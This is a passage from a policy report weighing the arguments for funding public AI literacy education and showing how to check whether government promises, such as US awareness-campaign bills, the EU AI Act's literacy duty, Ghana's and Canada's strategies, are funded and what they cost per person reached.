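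The figures have serious limits, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. The early users may already have been more skilled, and those who got poor results may have given up and dropped out of the sample. Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so it might have counted a conversation as a success when the user accepted a plausible but wrong answer, which is the mistake a literacy course should prevent.

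The best reply to the workforce-first position is that people learn from practice when they find out about their mistakes, and someone who accepts a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. Many employees in the Melbourne study relied on AI output without evaluating it, despite their practice with the tools.

Workforce training also does not reliably deliver what its supporters promise. Data & Society's policy brief *404 Job Not Found* (2026) describes American workers who take online courses and training bootcamps but find only short-term, low-wage and unsteady work. Others want to learn but cannot fit classes around their responsibilities, and a public literacy course would be hard for them to attend too.

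An experiment could settle whether practice alone teaches people to doubt a wrong answer, but not whether a government owes anything to an 80-year-old whose AI skills will never add to national output. People who think the spending should serve economic growth will put workers first, even if practice teaches those workers little.

### Regulation first

Other critics think that public education puts the burden on the wrong people. Tech Policy Press' *How shifting responsibility for AI harms undermines democratic accountability* argues that making users morally responsible for adapting to AI is often unjustifiable and holds back political change. The article compares this with climate change, where talk of responsible consumers has drawn attention away from political action, and social media, where companies have benefited from the idea that overuse is a personal problem. *It's Not the AI*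 (2025) takes the opposing view that individuals are responsible, and gives parents, children and friends the task of preparing vulnerable people for AI.

Adams and colleagues argue that governments should regulate AI. They consider literacy important but say that it "cannot replace protection", and they warn against asking children, workers and low-income communities to become more resilient to systems that governments barely regulate. In a foreword to their report, Vilas Dhar, who runs a foundation that funds work on AI, criticises his own field for favouring literacy campaigns because they are "measurable, fundable, and less contested". He points out that 106 countries are active on AI literacy, while 39 protect workers from AI-related harms.

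That comparison overstates the gap. The 106 countries include some that have only a government project on literacy, whereas all 39 have a policy framework for protecting workers. If only frameworks are counted, 71 countries have one on AI literacy and 39 have one on labour protection, which is still a large gap. Almost all of the literacy frameworks deal with schools, colleges and universities, so the figures are not evidence that governments are teaching the adult public instead of regulating.

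Defenders of education reply that regulation depends on people who understand it. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that competent users cannot repair a system that gives them no role, but that an appeals process has little value if people have not learned to use it. A claimant who does not know that software helped to refuse a benefit is unlikely to use a legal right to have a person review the decision.

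*Agentic Literacy Debt* (2026) gives a similar account of AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending email or making purchases. Agent platforms typically ask users for a single blanket permission. A regulator could require separate permissions for reading email and spending money, but users would still have to know which ones to grant. The paper recommends developing literacy alongside regulation and better design, and it treats a product's default settings as a form of teaching.

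The public seems to want both institutions and users to take responsibility for AI harms. Most participants in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) gave some responsibility to companies, regulators and government. Many also thought users should check AI output and avoid relying on it too much. The researchers warn against giving people responsibility without power, and they recommend teaching, a public role in governing AI, and features that help users verify answers.

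Whether courses delay regulation is a factual question, but it can't be settled from the international figures, because a country may start courses because they are easier to set up than regulation, not as an excuse to put it off. Nigeria has both a large technical training programme and a binding data protection law that covers children. Who should be responsible for avoiding harm is a question of values. But even someone who believes strongly in personal responsibility should accept that teaching millions of people to work around a defect wastes public money if a company can fix it cheaply.

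### Schooling and basic digital skills first

Du and Turner Lee report that a third of Americans lack foundational technology skills. They argue that people who cannot use a computer or a phone cannot engage with teaching about AI, and that national AI literacy initiatives will be "futile" without these basics. In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew US$2.75 billion under the Digital Equity Act, which funded internet access and digital skills through states and community groups, even as it announced new plans for AI education. Among other things, the money would have paid for "digital navigators", who help people individually with technology where they live.

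Others would start further back, with thinking skills. *focused on the wrong literacy* (2026), a Canadian blog post responding to the prime minister's call for AI literacy, argues that the core skill is critical thinking, which includes questioning one's own assumptions. *It's Not the AI* argues that children should master speaking, reading, writing, reflecting and debating, and notes that they now encounter AI before they have had the chance.

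The basic-skills argument is right about people who lack those skills. A government that offers only an online AI course will miss everyone who cannot get online, and the U.S. Department of Labor's framework accordingly treats digital literacy as a prerequisite. But "futile" is too strong, because by Du and Turner Lee's own figure, two-thirds of Americans already have the basic skills and could start learning about AI now. Their recommendation is milder, since they call digital and AI literacy complementary and want governments to make progress on both.

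Better schooling, as a substitute for public AI education, comes too late for people who have already left school. General critical thinking may not be enough either, because research on AI medical advice suggests that people find it hard to spot a chatbot's errors from the text alone. They also need to know how the technology fails.

This dispute is mostly about facts and budgets. Researchers can find out how many people lack basic skills, and whether people who reason well in general also judge chatbots well. A government would still have to weigh a large benefit to people with few digital skills against a smaller benefit to many others, as it does whenever it funds adult education.

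### Evidence first

A finance ministry or an auditor might reasonably refuse to pay until there is evidence that the programmes work. Much of the support for this position comes from researchers in the field. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development* reports that AI literacy has no universally accepted definition and no standard assessment, which makes it hard to compare programmes. In Stuff's *AI literacy* (2025), researchers who had developed a multiple-choice test found that it worked consistently in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, but said that reliable testing still needed much more work.

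Spending quickly without checking quality has produced bad results. Carmi and colleagues cite reports that Britain's AI Skills Hub listed courses that were fake, no longer existed, cost thousands of pounds or misdescribed British law. Requiring evidence of quality would have caught these faults before the public did.

If nobody spends money on courses, however, there will never be any evidence, because somebody has to run a course before anyone can test it. The sensible approach is to fund a course for a few thousand people, compare them with similar people who have not taken it, and expand it only if they do better. Waiting for certainty is a particular problem here because the technology changes so fast that a five-year study might end with results for a course about products nobody uses any more, and in the meantime people go on making medical and financial decisions with chatbots.

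This objection applies equally to workforce training, where missing definitions and weak tests are just as much of a problem. A ministry that funds that training without proof that it works has no good reason to demand proof only of a public course. Whether a course works is a factual question, but how much proof to require before paying for it is a judgement about which mistake is worse, wasting money on a useless course or leaving people without a useful one. A cheap awareness campaign needs less proof than an expensive course because less money is at risk.

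### Teaching people to trust AI

The arguments so far assume that teaching is meant to help the learner or the public. Some governments also want people to trust AI more so that they will use it more. The Government of Canada openly argues that Canadians will benefit from AI by adopting it, that they must learn to use it before they can adopt it, and that "to use it, they need to trust it". It calls trust "the north star" of its strategy and describes low literacy and low trust as the binding constraints on adoption. The strategy aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034.

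Critics regard teaching with this aim as promotion. Carmi and colleagues make this argument about Britain, where the government's action plan says that "we need to embrace AI". They say that the AI Skills Hub trains people to be "AI boosters" who overcome "AI blockers", and that it treats everyone as a worker or a consumer, with no room for "resisters or avoiders". They found little there about people's rights, how to negotiate over the use of AI at work, or whether to use AI for a given task. The government's research on the hub shows that some people avoid AI because they mistrust the companies that make it. Carmi and colleagues think those people are right. If so, a course that removed their mistrust would leave them worse informed.

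The worry is that a promoter, unlike a teacher, decides in advance what the audience should conclude. Suppose a nurse takes a course, learns how a chatbot handles data and decides not to put patient notes into it. The course has worked, but a ministry that measures success by adoption would record a failure and, over time, would have a reason to drop the lesson that changed the nurse's mind.

A defender of the Canadian strategy can point out that it defines literacy as the understanding that lets people judge AI's outputs and "decide for themselves where it belongs in their lives". The government promises to teach people to identify bias, misinformation, privacy risks and unsafe uses, and its stated goal is "informed participants" instead of passive users. It also proposes to earn trust by making AI safer, through new privacy and online safety laws, C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety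 Institute and a certification scheme for trustworthy products. Its reasoning is that people will not adopt technologies they consider dangerous. Distrust can also do harm, for instance when someone refuses to use a reliable translation tool and misses an appointment as a result.

This is a good answer to the charge that the strategy is just advertising, but it depends on the government delivering the protections. When the government published the strategy in June 2026, the laws and the certification scheme were still plans. It launched the literacy initiative in September, according to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026). If the courses come long before the safeguards, the government will be asking people for trust it has not yet earned. The promise to give every post-secondary student an AI agent also fits poorly with the promise that people will decide for themselves.

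Teaching people about AI may not produce the trust that governments want. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* reports that early studies link AI literacy with less anxiety, but describes the research as limited. The Melbourne study found that confidence in institutions mattered more for trust than literacy did. Aaronson and Zable argue that governments instead build trust by consulting people and showing what changed as a result, which few of the governments in their study did.

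Even if a trial showed that courses raise trust in AI, people would still disagree about whether governments should use public education to do that. Most people think it proper for governments to encourage vaccination, but a vaccination campaign concerns a specific product that regulators have tested and approved. "AI" covers thousands of products that vary in reliability, and the same chatbot may be reliable on one question and wrong on the next. General trust in AI is therefore the wrong thing to teach, even for a government that wants more people to use it. A ministry could instead aim for people to accept more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones, whether adoption rises or falls as a result.

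## How to check whether a strategy's education promise is funded

A government can promise public AI education in a national strategy and still not pay for it. Published documents usually show whether a promise is funded, although the strategy itself is often the least useful of them. The same check works for a bill, a presidential order or a legal duty on employers.

### The procedure

1. List every education promise in the government's own words, with its page number.
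2. Note who could use what it offers.
3. Look for an amount, a source of money, a period, a responsible body and a measurable target.
4. Class the promise as new money, repurposed money, in-kind provision or no money.

Das and colleagues made a good list of this kind for Canada's 2026 strategy, for use in a simulation. They picked out 20 policies, recorded the page for each, and separated existing initiatives from newly announced measures and future commitments. Readers easily miss these differences. An existing course listed in a strategy is not a new promise, and a statement that a government "plans to" introduce something is weaker than a commitment of a stated sum.

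To check who a programme is for, it helps to ask whether a 70-year-old retired bus driver could use it. The OECD describes a Spanish plan from 2023 that uses European Union recovery money to cover 70% of the cost of short courses, with learners or employers paying the rest. The source of the money is clear, and AI features strongly in the courses for 2025–2026. But the plan is for people aged 25 to 64, so the bus driver is too old for it.

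Large announcements often cover several audiences, so the reader has to work out how much money goes to each. Suppose a ministry announces 30 million for "AI skills" over three years. If 18 million goes to doctoral places, 9 million to employers and 3 million to evening classes open to anyone, the general public gets 1 million a year.

A strategy rarely includes the amount of money behind its education promise. In the United States the amount will be in an appropriations act, and in Britain and Canada in the spending estimates that go to Parliament. The next places to look are the department's spending plans, grant notices and contracts. Even a stated amount can be more than agencies will spend in the same period. An American House bill on science programmes, H.R. 5351, would authorise US$1,055 million a year from 2027 to 2031, or nearly US$5.3 billion. The Congressional Budget Office, which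 estimates the cost of bills, assumes that Congress will appropriate all of it, but expects agencies to spend only US$42 million in 2027 and a total of US$2.8 billion by the end of 2031. Programmes take years to start and to pay their bills.

A government can fund a promise without setting a target, but then nobody can tell whether the money achieved anything. A target has to be specific, such as "train 50,000 adults by 2028" rather than "improve AI literacy".

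Comparing the responsible body's budget before and after the promise usually shows whether the money is new. If the money was repurposed, the next step is to find out which programme shrank. If the documents leave this unclear, the entry should be "no money found", followed by a letter to the ministry.

### An American campaign without a budget

The American bills for an AI awareness campaign are useful for practising this check because they concern the general public and their funding clause is one sentence long. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act* (2024) as S. 4596. They reintroduced it with two more senators in May 2025 as S. 1699 (2025).

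S. 1699 would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set up a campaign that tells people how common AI is in daily life and improves their "AI consumer literacy". The bill defines this as understanding what different kinds of AI can and cannot do, and being able to use information about AI products to make responsible decisions. The department would spread its main messages by television, radio and the internet. It would also publish all the material on a website in various languages and update it every year.

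The content is ambitious for an awareness campaign. It includes people's legal rights, how to detect deepfakes and protect personal data, and what to ask the company behind an AI product. The department would also have to identify the groups most vulnerable to AI-enabled fraud, such as older people, and contact them directly.

| What to look for | S. 4596 (2024) | S. 1699 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | The general public, with extra outreach on fraud | The same |
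| Amount and source | None | None |
| Period | No end date | Five years from enactment |
| Responsible body | Secretary of Commerce | The same |
| Measures of success | Left to the secretary | Reach, engagement, adoption of best practices and satisfaction, plus any the secretary adds |
| Reports to Congress | One | Every year |

Both bills end with a clause that authorises no additional funds, so the promise belongs in the "no money" class. The department could still run the campaign with money it already has, wherever the purposes of that money allow, and Congress could appropriate more later. Staff could probably write the materials and run the website with existing money. Television advertising costs much more, but the bill lets the secretary bring in private or non-profit organisations with experience in public service campaigns, some of which might donate airtime. The campaign would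 probably run on a mixture of repurposed money and in-kind help, and its size would depend on what the department could spare.

Days after the senators introduced S. 1699, House Republicans proposed US$500 million for the same department, Commerce, according to FedScoop's *With trust in AI flagging, senators want Commerce to lead education campaign*. The money would have gone to modernising federal computer systems, partly with commercial AI.

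The campaign in S. 1699 is meant to improve understanding, but none of the four required indicators measures it. Millions of people could see an advertisement, click on it, like it and say that they now check pictures for signs of AI, without understanding any more than before. Adoption of best practices comes closest to a real result, but if the department measures it by asking people what they do, it will get the same kind of self-report that inflated the survey figures in Estonia and Brazil.

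This would cost little to fix. The secretary must already collect baseline data and is allowed to add indicators, so the department could give a sample of people a short test before the campaign and again each year. Senators could press for an amendment that made the test compulsory, even if they cannot get the campaign a budget.

No campaign exists yet. The Senate commerce committee approved S. 4596 on 31 July 2024, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The bill reached the Senate's calendar on 18 December, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Its successor, S. 1699, had not moved past referral to the committee by June 2026, according to LegiList, another tracker.

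In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Nanette Barragán, a Democrat, filed a bill of the same name, H.R. 7151 (2026), in January 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) describes similar content, including individuals' rights and how to identify AI-generated material, and mentions no money. Readers can check whether the bill includes funding by looking at the end, where both Senate versions have their funding clause. H.R. 7151 was also still in committee in June 2026, according to BillTrack50. Both live bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them, so anyone repeating this check later should look for new bill numbers.

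In September 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, one of S. 1699's sponsors, introduced a bill that would make the technology industry pay to help workers through the spread of AI. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) quotes a civil rights leader who praises the bill for putting "real money behind job training" and the head of a teachers' union who refers to a "Big Tech tax". Both descriptions come from supporters, and the tax can't be collected unless the bill becomes law. The bill is also aimed at workers, so S. 1699's campaign for the wider public still has no source of money.

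### An executive order that redirects grants

*Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*, the executive order (14277) that President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, declares a policy of promoting AI literacy "among Americans", and its opening mentions lifelong learners. But nearly all of its instructions to officials concern schoolchildren, teachers, apprentices and young people entering work. The instruction most likely to reach an adult already in work, such as a bus driver, tells the Department of Agriculture to give priority to AI in its Cooperative Extension System, a network that teaches outside formal education.

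Each promise relies on money or help that already exists:

| Promise | What the order relies on |
|---|---|
| Online AI literacy materials for schools | Commitments from industry, and any federal funding the task force can identify |
| Teacher training | Existing competitive grants under two education laws of 1965 |
| Apprenticeships in AI-related jobs | Existing discretionary funds and contracts |
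| AI skills for young people | Federal youth training funds, which the Labor Department encourages states to use |
| A national AI competition for students and teachers | Agencies' resources, including existing funding vehicles, and private partners |

The order therefore combines repurposed money with in-kind support, including companies' pledges to the White House. It states no total, and takes effect "subject to the availability of appropriations". It names a responsible body, a task force under the president's science adviser, and sets deadlines of 90 or 120 days for many actions. These actions are for officials to issue guidance or "take steps", so the government could meet all the deadlines without teaching anyone. The order leaves the Secretary of Labor to set the targets for apprenticeships and youth participation.

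Giving AI "priority" in a grant programme moves money without changing any budget total. Suppose a department has US$100 million for teacher training and receives good applications worth US$300 million. If it favours applications that mention AI, US$30 million that would otherwise have gone to reading or mathematics might go to AI projects, while the published budget stays at US$100 million. An auditor has to compare the grants awarded before and after the order to find the change, and decide which projects teach people about AI. Some may only buy AI tools for marking homework, a kind of use the order also allows.

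In July 2025 the Education Department told grant recipients that they could use existing federal funds for AI, and proposed to favour AI in its competitive grants. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in Education* (Tutor and Butcher, 2026) describes the department as "seeking to expand" the teaching of AI and computer science in schools. This is still an aim, with no stated amount of funding. The Department of Labor's voluntary literacy framework also has no budget of its own.

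The body responsible for a promise needs staff to deliver it. *What Trump's Draft Executive Order on AI Could Mean for Schools* (Prothero and Langreo, 2025) reported that the Education Department had about half as many staff as when Trump took office, and that the administration had eliminated the team that helped states and school districts use technology. John Bailey, who once ran that office, said it was hard to reconcile these cuts with a new national priority, though he thought a leaner department might still deliver it. A month before the AI order, Trump had signed another calling for the department's closure. *Trump unveils sweeping order to bring AI into US education* (Route Fifty, 2025) noted that it was unclear how the closure order would affect the AI plans.

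### Money that disappeared after the promise

The Digital Equity Act, whose funding the Trump administration withdrew in May 2025, would have passed almost every part of the check. Du and Turner Lee report that the 2021 infrastructure law provided US$60 million for states and territories to write plans, US$1.44 billion to carry them out, and US$1.25 billion for coalitions and community groups. The act also named its audience, including older people, people on low incomes, veterans, people with disabilities, rural residents and people with language barriers.

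The withdrawal came a few weeks after the AI education order. Trump called the programme unconstitutional and "racist", and Du and Turner Lee report that critics questioned whether the cancellation was legal. They add that over 90% of people in some rural states, including West Virginia and Mississippi, belonged to groups the act covered. Local organisations preparing to offer digital skills courses, technical support and cheap or free computers lost the funding they expected.

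Du and Turner Lee do not claim that the withdrawn money paid for the AI plans, and the administration gave different reasons for the two decisions. But it redirected grants towards people in school or starting work while cancelling the programme meant for many of the adults who are hardest to reach with an online AI course. A check on the AI order alone would have missed the cancellation. It is worth searching the previous two or three years for cancelled programmes with the same audience. It also helps to add to each entry the date of the check and the amount the government has actually paid out, because a promise can have a stated sum, a funding source and a law behind it and still produce no teaching.

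### A duty on employers in the European Union

A government can also promise education by requiring others to provide it. Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025. In its original form, it requires organisations that supply AI systems or use them professionally to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff and others who operate the systems for them, such as contractors, have a sufficient level of AI literacy.

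The article specifies no amount of money and no public source for it. Employers cover the course fees and working hours, unless they rely on a free course from their software supplier. What counts as "sufficient" depends on what staff already know and what they use AI for, so an auditor cannot work out how many people employers should have taught by a given date. Of the four classes, this belongs in "no money", but companies still bear a cost, so the entry should name the employer as the payer.

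National market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU law, were due to begin enforcing the AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the EU AI Act in August 2026. The Act sets maximum fines for many breaches but not for this one, and leaves the penalties to member states. Enforcement could therefore be strict in one country and almost absent in another, depending on how many inspectors each government pays for.

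In November 2025 the European Commission proposed softening the article as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The Commission and member states would encourage organisations to train their staff, but organisations would no longer have a general duty to do so. Users of high-risk systems would still have to make sure the people overseeing those systems are competent and trained.

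This wording would change who pays. A company that must ensure literacy has to fund it, but a ministry could meet a duty to encourage literacy by publishing a web page, and inspectors could not penalise companies for ignoring that encouragement. Many guides for employers quote the 2024 wording, so anyone checking Article 4 should use the consolidated text in force at the time.

### Reviews of many strategies

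Several researchers who have each reviewed many national strategies agree that most mention education, with workers and specialists as the priority. Schiff (2021), in *Education for AI, not AI for Education*, analysed the themes of 24 strategies and found that governments overwhelmingly valued education as a way to prepare the workforce and train more AI experts. He mainly looked at whether strategies discussed the use of AI in classrooms, which they largely did not, so his study is only indirect evidence about courses for the public.

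The University of Georgia's *How the world is preparing the workforce for AI* describes Lehong Shi's review of 50 countries, which assessed how detailed their plans were using six indicators: the plan's objective, how the government would reach its goals, examples of projects, their timelines, how the government would support them, and how it would measure success. Thirteen countries gave high priority to AI training and education, eleven of them in Europe, plus Mexico and Australia. The United States was among 23 in the medium group, and the other 14 were in the lowest.

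Almost every country wanted AI programmes in universities, and more than half planned training at work. Few had plans to teach basic AI skills to older or unemployed people. Shi's indicators overlap with the check above, but only the one on support comes close to measuring funding. A government could get a high rating for a detailed plan with no budget. The review also rates education and workforce training together, so a country's high rating may come entirely from workforce training.

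*The governance of artificial intelligence in Canada* (Attard-Frost, Brandusescu and Lyons) reviewed web content about 84 federal and provincial AI initiatives. Most concerned industry, research, the production and use of technology, or public administration, and relatively few dealt with AI education and training. The review came before the 2026 strategy and its literacy initiative, but it shows how little Canada had done about education in the years after it became the first country to publish a national AI strategy.

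Brookings' *How different countries view artificial intelligence*, a review of 34 national plans, is more useful on execution than on funding. Most plans lacked enough detail on responsibilities and deadlines, and omitted ways to measure performance. None had a communication strategy, and beyond putting the plans on websites, governments gave little detail on how they would explain AI's implications to citizens. The review also concludes that governments were "failing to consider funding realities", but this is not evidence about whether the plans were funded, because the detail under that heading is about how AI will affect public finances, for example by reducing income from speeding fines. The review is early, and many governments have since replaced the plans it covered.

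A newer study suggests that communication remains a low priority. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, found that 95 countries had a national strategy by the end of 2025 and coded 74 documents, leaving out strategies that were not in English or not public. They recorded whether each theme was present and copied the supporting passage. Building national capacity was a goal in 61 strategies, and 49 mentioned doing so through skills. Support for research appeared in 71, but few mentioned the use of media or collective debate.

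Coding a theme as present or absent shows what governments talk about, but it counts a strategy with one vague sentence on skills the same as one with a costed programme. Reviews that look at funding tend to cover subjects other than education. For instance, *Investing in AI for social good* examined European strategies and found no explicit funding figures for using AI to tackle social problems.

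These reviews support the claim that governments neglect education for the general public. They give much weaker support to the claim that most education promises are unfunded, because none of them sorted the promises by whether their funding was new, repurposed, in-kind or missing. Doing that would require comparing each country's strategy with its budget.

### Ghana's million young people

*Education-Centered Critical Policy Analysis of AI* (2026) is a detailed study of one strategy, Ghana's ten-year AI plan, which President Mahama launched in April 2026. Nyaaba, Bugri and colleagues extracted every reference to education and coded each under six headings, including teachers' professional learning, curriculum and assessment, and the protection of learners. They met weekly for about six weeks to settle disagreements. They are Ghanaian education researchers and acknowledge their professional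 interest in AI in schools.

The main promise is AI Ready Ghana, a programme that aims to train more than a million young people, from the first year of high school to the end of tertiary education, by 2033. It has a clear audience, a period and a measurable target, which is more than S. 1699 has. Spread evenly from the launch to the end of 2033, the target is about 130,000 people a year.

To reach more of the population, the strategy also proposes training through rural technology hubs and mobile laboratories, stipends, free learning materials, outreach by radio and in local languages, and AI training for people with disabilities and informal workers. The ministry would need to cost each of these separately, because a radio series and a fleet of mobile laboratories involve very different spending. A cheap online course would not be enough, because 4G coverage is 41% in rural areas and 88%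 in cities, according to the strategy.

Nyaaba and colleagues found the strategy stronger on ambition than on what would happen in schools. It lists subjects to teach but does not set out how teaching should progress from primary school upwards, what teachers should know about AI in any detail, or how to assess work pupils do with AI. For teacher training, it refers to existing courses. The baseline study it proposes would measure skills in the labour market, so it would not show how well the public understands AI.

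None of the study's six headings covers money, so it cannot show whether AI Ready Ghana has a budget. The study also notes that implementation plans may exist that were not available to it, and that later documents may fill some of the gaps. Based on the study alone, the programme should be recorded as "no money found". Before changing that to "no money", a campaigner should search Ghana's national budget and the communications ministry's spending plans, because a minister could refute that claim with a single budget line.

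## How much is spent, and how to work out the cost per person

In June 2026, Canada's promise of AI training for everyone was classed as "no money found", like Ghana's. By September the government had committed C$13 million to it. That is about C$12 for each person the government hopes to reach, but the cost per person can be ten times higher depending on whom you count.

### Canada's promise in June

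Canada's national strategy, *AI for All*, described a substantial gap in AI training and literacy and called closing it "the foundation on which everything else depends". It promised a National AI Literacy Initiative with entry-level training for all Canadians, and chose public libraries and community organisations as partners to take it to rural, remote and northern regions. The initiative's numerical targets were to reach one million entry-level post-secondary students and train more than 3,000 educators. Neither the strategy nor the accompanying Prime Minister's Office announcement gave a budget for the initiative.

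The government did put prices on most of its other large plans:

- C$700 million more for the Compute Access Fund, which subsidises computing power for smaller companies
- C$500 million for regional agencies that help businesses adopt AI
- C$500 million for a fund that invests in technology companies
- C$200 million for health projects, and another C$200 million for health data
- C$130 million to turn the national AI institutes' research into businesses
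- C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and C$50 million for artists and other creators
- C$30 million for CanCode, which teaches digital skills to schoolchildren and their teachers.

These add up to C$2.36 billion, excluding loans from the state development bank and money from the 2025 budget. This is consistent with the "more than $2.3-billion in new spending" given in CFA's *Ottawa's AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026), a reprinted *Globe and Mail* report. A literacy budget of C$13 million would be too small to show up in that rounded figure, but no such budget appears in the strategy's text.

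### The launch in September

The amount became public on 9 September, when ministers launched the initiative at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton. Amii, one of Canada's three national AI institutes, is writing the courses and leading their delivery. The C$13 million appears in the Government of Canada's news release (2026) only in a quotation from Eleanor Olszewski, the minister responsible for economic development in the Prairie provinces. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, gave the same figure at the event, according to BetaKit's *Canada unveils national AI literacy initiative* (2026).

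The initiative has three streams. Students get a free three-hour course through their college or university. Schoolteachers get six chapters of online training and classroom resources. Everyone else gets a course that takes about 90 minutes, Solomon told the technology news site BetaKit (*Minister says Canada's national AI literacy training will go live next month*, 2026).

The target for students was still up to one million, but the target for educators had risen from 3,000 to more than 50,000. The funding was the same, but the government had changed what it was counting. In June it promised to "train" educators "with AI learning kits in their classrooms". In September it expected to "reach" them, which for an online course could mean that they opened the first chapter. According to Amii (2026), more than 6,600 teachers had already been through its professional development and more than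 2,370 had access to its learning kits, so the target of 3,000 teachers with kits was close to what Amii had already done. The target of 50,000 is for 2031.

The student target also depends on what counts as reaching someone. The 61 colleges and universities in Amii's existing consortium "represent" more than 900,000 students. That is the number who could take the course, whether or not they have. With a few more members, the consortium could represent a million students even if none of the new students had started the course.

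The third stream is meant for the general public and has no target. Solomon said in November that it would be available to "every single Canadian" in December, but Amii planned a more gradual release. The course was due to start on 4 December with community organisations, whose feedback would shape a later version that anyone could take online.

### Whether the C$13 million is new

Canada's initiative now has a funding amount and a responsible body, but the launch documents do not state where the money comes from, what period it covers, or whether it is additional to existing budgets. The right entry for now is "funded, source not stated".

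Canadian federal departments have to publish their grants and contributions above C$25,000, and an entry for Amii should show which department is paying, under which programme, and when the agreement begins and ends. The regional development agency for the Prairies is a good place to start, since its minister announced the sum. Comparing the agency's budget before and after June would show whether the money is new or repurposed. Budget 2026 (5 November) is also worth searching, though its best-known AI item is C$1 billion for AI in the public service (Pringle, 2026, *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*).

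Even if all the money is new, some of the teaching already existed. Amii had a three-hour module for students in its earlier programme, *AI Workforce Readiness*, which aimed to teach more than 125,000 students a year with support from Google's charitable arm. The federal initiative builds on that consortium. Google had also announced its own C$13 million fund in June 2025 to train more than two million Canadians through four organisations, including Amii, according to Decoder.ca's *Google Launches $13M AI Fund in Canada* (2025). As far as anyone has shown, the federal and Google sums are the same by coincidence, so a reader who finds "C$13 million for AI training in Canada" should check whose money it is before adding it to a total.

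### From a total to a cost per person

A cost per person is a total divided by a number of people, and most disputes about it are really about which people to put underneath. It helps to work through the possibilities in order:

1. Divide the total by the reach, the number of people who could use the programme or registered for it.
2. Divide it by the number who finished.
3. Divide it by the number who can do something afterwards that they could not do before.
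4. Leave out the people who would have learned the same thing anyway.

For Canada, the first step is to divide C$13 million by 1,050,000 students and educators, which gives C$12.38 per person. The second step needs an assumption because the government has not published a completion rate. Large open online courses often lose most of the people who register, while courses that lecturers assign for marks lose few. Amii's student course could follow either pattern, depending on how each college uses it.

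| Share of the 1,050,000 who finish | Finishers | Cost per finisher |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,050,000 | C$12 |
| Half | 525,000 | C$25 |
| One in ten | 105,000 | C$124 |
| One in fifty | 21,000 | C$619 |

The third step is impossible at the moment. BetaKit's *Q&A* (2026) reports that Cam Linke, Amii's chief executive, had no specific metric for when an average Canadian is AI-literate, and talked instead about giving people "agency". If one in ten people finished and half of those learned something that a test could detect, the cost would be C$248 per person who learned.

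For the fourth step, suppose that Amii would have gone on teaching 125,000 students a year without federal money. That makes 625,000 students over the strategy's five years. The initiative would then add 375,000 students and up to 50,000 educators, at about C$31 for each extra person reached. The 625,000 is an upper estimate of how many students Amii would have taught anyway, because nobody knows whether Google would have kept paying. If Google's support was about to end, the federal money saved the programme and should be credited with all the students.

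These figures also count the whole C$13 million as spending on students and educators. Some of it presumably pays for the public course, which would lower the cost of the student and educator streams, but the government has not published a breakdown.

### What other people pay

The total should include everyone's spending, but governments usually publish only their own share. If a librarian who earns C$40 an hour needs four hours to prepare and run a session of the 90-minute course for 12 people, the librarian's time costs C$160. That is a little over C$13 per person, more than the initiative's average cost for the whole course. The launch documents do not show whether community organisations get any of the initiative's C$13 million for this work. If they don't, the published figure leaves out their in-kind help.

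Teachers' time is a larger cost. If each of the six chapters takes an hour, 50,000 teachers would spend 300,000 hours on them. At C$50 an hour, that is C$15 million, again more than the whole initiative. Either the provinces pay for it by releasing teachers from other work, or the teachers use their own time.

### Online courses and classes with a teacher

Online courses look cheap per person because most of their cost does not depend on how many people take them. Suppose a course costs C$3 million to write, translate and keep up to date, plus C$1 per learner to run. The cost per learner is C$31 with 100,000 learners and C$4 with a million. When a teacher takes classes of twelve, the second class costs nearly as much as the first. An average of C$12 per person is plausible for an online course but too low for small classes.

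Canada has also paid for the more expensive kind of training. In September 2025 it gave Amii C$9 million to train nearly 5,000 energy workers, or about C$1,800 each. Linke called this "foundational AI literacy" in the announcement (Government of Canada, 2025), and he describes the national initiative in much the same words. At that price, C$13 million would train about 7,200 people.

The energy workers' training was probably longer and more closely tied to their jobs, so the two prices are not directly comparable. But length alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If the workers' course took a full 40-hour week, it would cost C$45 an hour, compared with about C$4 an hour for the student course at full enrolment. The extra money presumably paid for instructors, adapting the material to the industry and recruiting people who would not have signed up on their own. A public programme for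 older people or people who are rarely online would need some of those things too.

Programmes would be easier to compare on price if governments published four figures for each one: the total cost, the hours of teaching, the number of people who started and the number who finished. None is hard to collect for an online course, since the software records the last three.

### The share of the strategy

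The other common calculation compares the education budget with the rest of the strategy. The C$13 million for education is about 0.6% of the strategy's C$2.3 billion. The C$700 million for the Compute Access Fund is 54 times as large, and the C$1 billion for AI in the public service is 77 times. A campaigner can reasonably quote these figures alongside the phrase "the foundation on which everything else depends".

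The ratios leave out much public money. CanCode's C$30 million goes to non-profit organisations that teach digital skills, including AI, to children from kindergarten to the end of high school. Adding all of it to the literacy initiative would raise the share to about 1.9%. The government is also spending C$50 million over five years on Job Bank, its employment website, which now has a platform listing free and cheap short courses for adults, some of them on AI. But that sum also pays for job-matching software and comes from the 2025 budget, so it does not belong in a share of the C$2.3 billion.

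Provinces run and largely fund Canada's schools, so if a computing teacher in Manitoba spends a month on AI, the cost does not appear in any federal figure. Alberta also put C$50 million behind Amii's research in July (Kervin, 2026, *Alberta puts $50 million behind Amii's AI research*). That money goes to the same institute as the federal literacy money and is nearly four times as much, but it is for research and should not be counted in an education total.

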